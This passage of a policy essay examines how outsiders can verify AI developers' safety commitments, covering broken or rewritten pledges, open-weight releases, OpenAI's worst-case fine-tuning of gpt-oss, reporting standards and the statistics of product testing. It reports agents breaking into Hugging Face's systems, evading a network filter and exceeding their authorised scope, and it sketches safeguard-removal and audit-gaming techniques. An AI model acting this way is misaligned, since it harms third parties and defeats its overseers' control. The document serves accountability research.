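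It is unclear how much computing power OpenAI promised for each year. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether OpenAI would count the commitment as 20 per cent every year, as 5 per cent a year for four years, or as very little until a large final instalment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 300 a year later. A fifth of the original stock is 20 units, or 5 units a year over four years, which is less than 2 per cent of the later total. So on the most generous reading, a share of 1 to 2 per cent might not be a breach.

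The four years also run until July 2027, and outsiders don't know how much computing power OpenAI had at the start, so the literal promise is impossible to judge. If the sources are right, though, OpenAI broke the promise as its recipients understood it. Leike told The New Yorker that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that OpenAI got much of the benefit of the pledge without giving the team the computing power it expected.

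### Promises rewritten before they applied

Anthropic's best-known commitment was its promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. It loosened that promise in February 2026 without ever having had to decide whether to honour it. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described the change as a retreat from a unilateral pause to a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do.

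The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. If only the careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic also argued that a single company can't achieve some of the strongest safeguards without help from governments or the rest of the industry. In place of its promise to pause, it offered regular risk reports, published safety roadmaps and outside review, which are at least easier to check.

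The reviewer replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pause commitments. The reviewers worry that each company now excuses itself from strict rules if its competitors don't follow similar ones, which gives each a reason to wait for the others. From 2024 to 2026, the same four companies also reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models.

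Revising a safety policy could be breaking a promise or learning from experience. A company that never revised its policy would be stuck with what it believed in 2023, when nobody knew much about how to test for these risks. Changing the text openly is also far better than quietly ignoring it, because outsiders can at least see what the company now commits to. GovAI's preference for companies being honest about their constraints seems right, but incomplete.

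But it matters what the company learned. If Anthropic had discovered that one of its tests didn't work, dropping the test would be a straightforward correction. In 2026, though, Anthropic already knew that competitors might not stop. Version 2.2 of its policy allowed it to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable protections. The rewrite brought this exception closer to being the rule, in the same month that Anthropic said it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached its AI research threshold. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if Anthropic weakened the promise because it was about to become harder to keep.

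thezvi's complaint that people had relied on the old version is also fair. Some presumably joined Anthropic because of it, and others cited it as evidence that companies could regulate themselves. For them the change works much like a breach, even if Anthropic made it in good faith and never violated the text in force at the time. An outsider deciding how far to trust the next conditional promise should probably assume that the developer will reconsider it when the condition is about to be met. A developer could reduce this problem by making looser rules apply only after a long notice period, or only with the agreement of an outside body.

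### Promises kept at a cost

Developers have also sometimes accepted a real loss to keep a commitment. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. This is unusually good evidence that a company kept its word, because the other party to the dispute was a government department with no interest in making Anthropic look principled.

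Outsiders know far less about how the military used the model. The Future of Life Institute recounts that journalists pressed Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used, but maintained that its use hadn't crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Developers can't easily enforce limits on uses they can't see, and it may be impossible for anyone outside the military to judge whether this limit was respected.

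OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 after a serious failure. In July, agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not just at release, for models that reach its "Critical" level of risk. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. Axios reported later that month that OpenAI had also suspended, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

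In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

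These decisions must have been expensive, and the August one looks like a conditional promise that OpenAI kept once the condition was met, or nearly met. Outsiders could confirm only part of this. They know the break-in happened because Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents, and outside investigators later examined it. They could also see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't come out in October as planned, but not whether training really stopped, which runs the pause covered, or what the internal tests had found. Office of Representative Casar (2026) published a letter, dated 10 August, complaining that OpenAI had yet to release the relevant logs and had failed to detect the incident for several days.

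The pauses are also weaker evidence of good character than their cost suggests. A company that has just accidentally attacked another company, and faces questions from members of Congress about negligence, has strong reasons to pause even if it cares little about its safety framework. A pause that nobody outside the company was demanding would be stronger evidence. The delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November may turn out to be an example, but it is too recent to count as a promise kept.

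Other promises demand less of developers but are easier to confirm. OpenAI's (2025) account of its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit lists work with two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, and public bounties for security flaws. Either evaluator could have denied a false claim that it had worked with OpenAI, and anyone could look up the bounties. This doesn't establish that the testing was thorough.

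### Breaches that nobody sees

Nearly everything known about this record comes from promises that outsiders can see being broken. Outsiders noticed that xAI's framework was late because xAI had promised it by a certain date. They learned that OpenAI hadn't provided the computing power it pledged only because several people talked to reporters, at a time when departing employees could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. (Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this.) If those people had kept quiet, OpenAI would probably still appear to be keeping the pledge. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, with a point for advancing safety research, and under the scoring rules the leaks couldn't have changed that.

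Some breaches may stay hidden even from people with a formal right to know. The New Yorker reported, in a passage thezvi quotes, that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman had spent many hours briefing OpenAI's board without mentioning it. One board member learned of it from an employee who pulled her aside as she left a meeting.

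This selection effect can make companies look more or less reliable than they are. Suppose companies make 100 promises, 40 of which outsiders can check, and break 4 of those 40 and 24 of the 60 hidden ones. If one in six of the hidden breaches leaks, the public knows of 8 breaches among 44 promises, or 18 per cent, when the true rate is 28 per cent. If the companies had broken only 6 of the hidden promises, the public would know of 5 breaches among 41, or 12 per cent, and the true rate would be 10 per cent. The companies look slightly too unreliable in the second case because leaks usually reveal broken promises rather than kept ones.

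The true rate nearly triples between the two cases, while the visible rate rises by only half. A fairly good public record is therefore compatible with very different conduct inside the companies. Companies are probably also more tempted to break the hidden promises.

Much of the evidence against candid companies also comes from their own disclosures. OpenAI, the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index to disclose how its outside testing relates to internal use of its models, reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Its competitors may do better or worse, but they can't be criticized on this point because they haven't disclosed what they do. A few of these promises now have legal force in some American states, and critics have already alleged breaches, but those allegations also began with something a company had published or failed to publish.

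## Would publishing the weights make the commitments checkable?

Publishing the weights would let outsiders check some of a developer's claims about what its model can do, but not much else. It would also end some promised safeguards, because a company can't monitor or withdraw a model that other people run on their own computers. Most of the dispute over open-weight models is about whether the extra scrutiny is worth that loss.

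### What testers can do with the weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and read outputs. It calls for white-box access, which lets auditors see and alter everything inside the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. The paper also calls for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model, which publishing the weights does not provide.

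The simplest advantage of having the weights is that the model stays the same. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier one. This helped users, but anyone who repeated the tests afterwards would have been testing a different model. A developer that knows which tests are coming can also change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With a downloaded copy, two laboratories that disagree can run the same test on the same model.

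Testers with the weights can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. With black-box access, the auditor can try thousands of prompts and find no difference, but the next prompt might reveal one. With the activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, so it is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to them. A better classifier might still succeed, though, and Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are still imperfect.

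Fine-tuning, or training the model further, is probably the most useful check on safety commitments that published weights allow. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this tends to hide a dangerous ability rather than remove it, and a small amount of further training can bring it back. A tester who sees only refusals therefore learns little about what the model could do for someone who had stolen or downloaded it. Fine-tuning the model lets the tester estimate its worst-case capability.

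*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is a fair point about closed products, which combine a model with filters and other controls. A thorough check needs both the weights and the product, because testing the weights alone reveals nothing about the filters, and a tester with only the product can't easily tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request.

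Developers can give auditors white-box access without publishing the weights. Casper, Kolt and their co-authors suggest that developers let auditors run tests through an interface that prevents copying, or host them on site, much as nuclear facilities host the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors. Cryptographers are also working on ways to prove claims about weights while keeping them secret. The main benefit of publication is that the developer can't choose who examines the model. For example, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which was close to the best closed models, so independent researchers could study it without asking permission.

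### What the weights leave out

Outsiders can't reliably reconstruct a model's training data from its weights. This matters because developers often say they have removed dangerous material from that data. Casper and colleagues reported in 2026 that such filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies but was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anyone can download the weights of gpt-oss, but outsiders would struggle to work out why the filtering failed, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it.

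Weights also contain no record of who approved a release or whether anyone objected. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the company's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releasing models, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). Meta published the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, at the same time. Nobody could tell from those weights whether the board had ever used its authority.

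Published weights also provide no information about the models a developer keeps to itself, how well it guards them, or whether it monitors its own products for misuse. Some serious incidents begin inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of OpenAI's own testing, and examining the weights OpenAI had already published wouldn't have alerted anyone to the risk.

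A developer that publishes one model's weights may not publish the next. Meta became known in AI for its open-weight Llama models but launched Muse Spark as a closed model. In August 2026 it said it would focus on open weights again, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

The alternative is for a developer to open its practices, which would mean publishing its training data, methods, test records, safety decisions and incident logs. The two kinds of openness would let outsiders check different commitments:

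| Commitment | With open weights | With open practices | What neither would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can or can't do | Largely, for that model, given enough skill and money | Partly: outsiders could judge the tests and thresholds | Whether a cleverer tester would get more out of it |
| Safeguards | Only those trained into the model | Mostly, from configurations and logs | Whether they would stop an attack nobody has tried |
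| Process | No | Yes, if the records are complete | Whether the records are honest |
| Future conduct | No | Only the rules and past decisions | Whether the developer will keep its word next time |

Open practices would cover more of the commitments than open weights, but they are easier to fake. A developer willing to break a promise might also leave the breach out of its log. If it publishes the weights, however, it can't stop people who download the model from discovering that the model does something the developer said it couldn't.

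### Open about one thing and closed about another

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes access to models as a spectrum, from systems a company reserves for its own use to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. This describes access reasonably well, but developers don't fit neatly on a single scale of openness.

| | Practices mostly closed | Practices partly or fully open |
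|---|---|---|
| **Open weights** | DeepSeek | The OLMo project |
| **Closed weights** | Midjourney | Anthropic |

DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and describes some of its training methods in technical papers, but it hadn't published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in 2026. Anthropic publishes a safety framework, system cards and risk reports but keeps its weights secret. Midjourney, which makes image generators, is closed in both respects. It scored among the lowest in Stanford's transparency index, and Stanford CRFM had to compile its report because the company didn't submit one. Stanford also had to compile Anthropic's report, so a company can publish a lot about safety without being open about other subjects.

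The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes the weights of its OLMo models along with the training data, the code and copies of the models saved during training. Someone who doubts a claim about the training data can search it, and someone with enough computing power could repeat the training. But OLMo models are considerably less capable than the leading closed ones, so the institute has fewer dangers to make promises about. It also doesn't depend on selling access to its models.

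Most open-weight developers publish much less. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, 376 included some safety information, and only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Cards from Meta and Google used the most safety-related terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used relatively few. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much its card contained.

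These figures probably make the developers look better than they should, because Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, and a card can mention biological weapons without reporting any tests. They complain that many cards warn vaguely about harmful content without explaining how the developer tested the model or when its safeguards fail.

Closed developers generally document safety better than open-weight ones. The four companies without a published safety framework in the Future of Life Institute's index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) all release open-weight models. Xiaomi also releases open-weight models, called MiMo, but neither this index nor Stanford's covers the company, so its safety documentation has no comparable grade.

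Unlike most open-weight developers, Meta has a framework. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and describes how the company decided to deploy the model and how it protects the weights. But that report accompanied a closed model.

The index doesn't show that publishing weights makes companies careless about documentation. The closed developers at the top are also richer, so they have more people to write it, and their models are closer to dangerous thresholds, so they have more to explain. With so few companies, it is hard to separate these causes. OpenAI also documented the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss in considerable detail.

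### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025. Under the company's framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI can add filters to a closed model and ban customers who misuse it. Neither measure works once the weights are published, so OpenAI needed to know how dangerous gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it.

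In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) played the part of an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, then made another with extra training in biology and web browsing, and a third with extra training on hacking contests. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability level.

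| Test | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge of biology | One point above o3 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below o3 and the expert baseline of 54% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below o3 and the expert threshold of 36.4% |
| Professional-level hacking contests | Three points below o3 |
| Simulated attacks on computer networks | No successes without hints, like the other models tested |

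OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds. METR (2025) pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The conclusion about gpt-oss therefore depended heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions on published laboratory procedures. The OpenAI researchers also admit that they may not have drawn out everything gpt-oss could do. Their tools were fairly basic, their training data was limited, and they didn't restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had removed before the original training.

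OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company didn't ask outsiders to repeat the retraining because few organisations outside the big AI companies have the infrastructure or expertise. That may well be true, but as a result the reviewers mostly judged evidence that OpenAI had produced.

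OpenAI also set narrow terms for the review. METR could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI didn't ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review excluded better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account of the review. It says the approval process didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between an early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version.

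The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. OpenAI added training data on spotting errors in laboratory procedures, created a test using unpublished procedures, and reported refusals separately from genuine failures. METR, which made 17 of the recommendations, says OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of those 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

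OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts on every test and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected it to add little. The second was to stop using ProtocolQA to set thresholds because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. The third was to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI said this would reveal little because closed models rarely refused the mostly harmless questions in its tests.

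The most important disagreement is over METR's recommendation that OpenAI provide clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI lists this among the changes it made, but METR considers it only partially addressed because OpenAI never published the criteria. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. So an outsider could download gpt-oss, repeat every test perfectly and still not know whether the model had met OpenAI's criteria for High.

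Repeating the tests would be hard anyway, because it would take a lot of computing power and some of the questions are private. OpenAI also kept the retrained versions to itself, which seems sensible. Most outsiders could begin testing only after the release, when OpenAI could no longer take the model back, even if the results were alarming.

### The dispute over open release

OpenAI could withdraw the faulty version of GPT-4o from its own products, but it can't withdraw copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face users were downloading gpt-oss more than three million times a month, according to the 2026 paper by Casper, O'Brien and their co-authors. Users of an open-weight model can switch off any filters that come with it, and thousands of altered models with weakened safeguards are already circulating. A developer can't honestly promise to monitor how people use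 such a model, or to withdraw it if it proves dangerous.

A usage policy does little to limit how people use an open-weight model. OpenAI released gpt-oss with a usage policy, but under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives users broad rights to use and change the model. Chae and colleagues argue that this licence doesn't allow for restrictions on use, and that developers of open-weight models usually can't detect violations anyway.

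Supporters of openness think scrutiny is worth these costs. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer, and that tight control by a few companies is not the only way to prevent large-scale harm. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed it. He has long warned about a handful of companies controlling the systems people get their information from. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that publishes its own models, argues that researchers outside the big companies can't do much safety research without access to weights. If a company's secrecy is the reason outsiders can't trust it, supporters of openness would rather remove the secrecy than rely on evaluators the company has picked.

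This argument is strongest where the developer has an incentive to hide something. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't stop critics from studying the model, even if it refuses to cooperate with them. Open weights also help people test closed models. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open models. Criminals can also develop attacks this way.

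The comparison with ordinary open-source software is less convincing. When a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser, the developers publish a fix and users install it to protect themselves. If the flaw is that an open-weight model helps people make weapons, the developer can publish a safer version, but the people who want weapons will keep the old one. Researchers who examine the model can still warn governments and help improve the next one, but their work doesn't fix the copies already in circulation.

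Supporters can reply that withholding one model achieves little if comparable ones are already available. This is why OpenAI also looked at marginal risk, the danger that gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. It found that another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of its biology tests. OpenAI hadn't retrained those other models, so it probably underestimated them and overstated how much gpt-oss would add. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports a related argument from Zuckerberg about competition between countries, in which he complains of American restrictions that benefit foreign laboratories.

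Marginal risk is reasonable to consider for a single release, but it is a poor rule for a series of releases. Suppose that models become dangerous at a score of 70 on some test, and the best open model scores 55. If five developers in turn each released a model that scored three points higher than the last, the fifth model would reach 70, yet each developer could truthfully say it had added little. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

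The 2026 paper cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. If that still holds, open models could match the hacking abilities of OpenAI's Astra during 2027, whether or not OpenAI publishes Astra's weights. As supporters of openness could point out, closed developers' safeguards therefore only delay access to such abilities. The delay is useful if governments and companies use it to fix vulnerable systems, and publishing the strongest models immediately would eliminate it.

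Publishing the weights of the most capable models seems a poor way to make safety commitments checkable. It would mainly help people check claims about capabilities, which auditors with white-box access could do without the weights being public. Publishing is much easier to justify for models that remain well below dangerous thresholds even after determined retraining, because it has real research benefits and a mistake would do less harm. A developer could release such a model in stages, letting various kinds of outsiders retrain and attack it before publishing the weights. Those outsiders would also need to know the threshold in advance, which OpenAI didn't disclose for gpt-oss.

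## What can outsiders check from public documents and the public product?

Outsiders can read a developer's system cards and ask its product questions without special access. This can expose false claims, but it isn't a good way to confirm true ones. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), researchers from more than twenty organisations conclude that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate.

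### Claims in public documents

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) examined whether readers could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the material released with them. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to assess whether someone else could reproduce each result. Only 21 per cent of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer hadn't fully described the test procedure, or readers lacked access to something the test depended on.

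Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the 21 per cent is only a rough figure. The audit took about four claims from each of 16 documents, so the result depends a lot on which claims it took. Even if the claims had been a random sample, 13 successes out of 61 would be compatible with a true share of about 13 to 33 per cent. A claim that readers can't verify may also still be true.

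Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 38 per cent of 412 claims as well supported and 20 per cent as unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26 per cent well supported and 28 per cent unsubstantiated. But the claims came from model cards on Hugging Face, which mostly hosts open-weight models, and from reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, so the figures are weak evidence about closed developers' system cards.

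### What it takes to check one score

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Its predecessor, o1, got the same score, so a reader might reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, explain why that conclusion would have been wrong. OpenAI asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends asking for every correct answer on the list, which is considerably harder. When SecureBio tested the models that way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. Both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version.

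OpenAI wasn't hiding anything here. Its report mentioned the single-answer format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later. But a reader who wanted to know what the 59 per cent meant would have needed quite a lot of information:

| What a reader needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version on sale may differ from the one the developer tested |
| Test set | OpenAI used an early variant with slightly different questions |
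| Prompts | Better instructions, more attempts or extra tools can raise a score |
| Safeguards on or off | A model that refuses to answer can look like one that doesn't know the answer |
| Scoring | SecureBio's stricter format gave o3 44 per cent instead of 59 |
| Threshold for concern | Without one, the same score could be reassuring or alarming |

Developers often leave out the last of these. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores in biology and chemistry only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, and the picture became more worrying: Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (In one of these comparisons, the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model.)

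### Reporting standards

After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned this sort of list into *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. The standard has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives. A report should state, for example, how many questions the test contains, how many times the developer ran it, which safeguards were active, and what result would have changed the developer's mind. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

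Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. All three reports came out before the standard did. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests, Anthropic at most 11 of 23, and Google at most 5 of 19. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

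None of the three met the remaining seven criteria. No report included a sample question, fully described how the developer had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would refute its conclusions. Anthropic described one private test as 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps in making them. Readers couldn't tell whether a good score required planning an attack or only remembering facts. One sample question, redacted if necessary, might have cleared this up.

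STREAM covers the quality of the reporting but, as McCaslin and colleagues make clear, not the quality of the tests. A developer could meet every criterion while describing an easy test in great detail and leaving out a test that went badly.

Other standards cover things that STREAM doesn't. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes reporting the circumstances of an evaluation, which can affect the result as much as the method does. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* treat each published result as a claim and each missing detail as a claim the developer hasn't made. This approach is more charitable than that of the buyer in Milgrom's model, who assumes that anything missing is bad news. It is probably also fairer while there is no agreed list of what developers should report.

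Developers can also disclose the same thing in ways that readers can't compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines what three developers publish about their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic and OpenAI report scores for several of the same concepts but define and measure them differently. The paper's own scores are somewhat subjective because its 1-to-5 rubric defines only the two ends.

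### Comparing a promise with a published number

Documents are most useful when a developer commits to a number and then publishes a result. xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing it, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes this as a company ignoring its own rules. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that acts on its own.

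Anyone could spot this discrepancy without access to xAI's records. But xAI could have avoided the criticism by not publishing the score, or by leaving numbers out of its framework, as most developers do.

Readers also need to know which version of a promise was in force. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article, records changes to AI companies' safety policies on a public site, Watchtower. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. Trackers like these pick up very small changes. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that OpenAI had altered one sentence of its Frontier Governance Framework in July, switching a reference from one of its articles to another.

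Most, but not all, edits of this kind are harmless. When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He complained that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). Other experts praised the same update for its clearer risk categories. Outsiders can compare the two versions and see that the requirement is gone, but they can't tell from the texts whether OpenAI had been running the tests before the update or stopped running them afterwards.

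### What product tests can prove

Outsiders can test the product themselves instead of relying on the developer's account of it, and a single counterexample refutes a claim that the product never does something. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outside researchers found in released models. Some researchers got around safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. Others used the developers' own fine-tuning services to remove safeguards without being detected.

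It is much harder to show that a product is safe. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 requests that the product should refuse, and it refuses them all. If it really failed once in every 1,000 such requests, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials.)

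At a failure rate just under this limit, a product that received 10 million such requests a day would fail almost 10,000 times a day. A developer might tolerate that many rude answers, but hardly that many useful answers about nerve agents. To bring the limit down to ten failures a day, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester wrote 30 questions and reworded each of them 100 times, the product might handle all versions of a question the same way. The 3,000 trials would then provide little more evidence than 30, and the failure rate could be almost 10 per cent. The limit also doubles if the person or program marking the answers misses half of the dangerous ones.

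Finally, the trials have to resemble real use. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million daily requests come from skilled attackers, who succeed half the time. They get 500 dangerous answers a day, but a tester who drew 3,000 requests at random from this traffic would have an 86 per cent chance of seeing none of them. Testers can learn more by imitating attackers, but a clean result then covers only the attacks the testers thought of.

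Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Position* that no amount of behavioural testing can verify some of the claims that AI rules now require, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model with a hidden objective might behave well until it encountered some rare situation, so thousands of good answers would be weak evidence that a model had none. They seem right about such claims, but many safety commitments are more modest. For example, if a developer promises that its product refuses a certain class of request, testers can check that reasonably well.

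### Whether users get the model that was tested

A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had run further safety tests.

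A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along. The jump in the score doesn't prove this, since Deep Think spends longer on each question, but it was a good reason to ask which model outsiders were using that week, and they still don't know.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical method for checking whether a product runs the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends both the same prompts several times and measures how similar the answers are. If the models are the same, the product's answers should resemble the copy's about as much as the copy's answers resemble each other. To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and measures the difference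 between them.

The method had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. If the test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of faithful copies, only one or two of the 11 would be false alarms. The differences may be innocent, because companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run.

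That test needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders have for Llama but not for closed models. Outsiders can still compare a closed product with its past behaviour. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, which repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records what they refuse to discuss. They used it on two OpenAI models, OpenAI's content filter and DeepSeek, and found evidence that it could detect policy changes the companies hadn't announced. An evaluator that tested a model before launch could do something similar by keeping the model's answers and comparing them with the released product's.

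A developer can also try to pass an audit by changing only the answers it gives the regulator. Volkswagen did much the same with its diesel cars, whose software cut emissions when it detected a laboratory test. To catch this kind of manipulation, *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, by Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, proposes that auditors check a company's answers against what they already know about the task. The paper warns against relying on public knowledge, such as a public dataset. The company presumably has the same dataset and can make its answers fit. It also helps if testers use ordinary accounts, so that the company can't pick them out.

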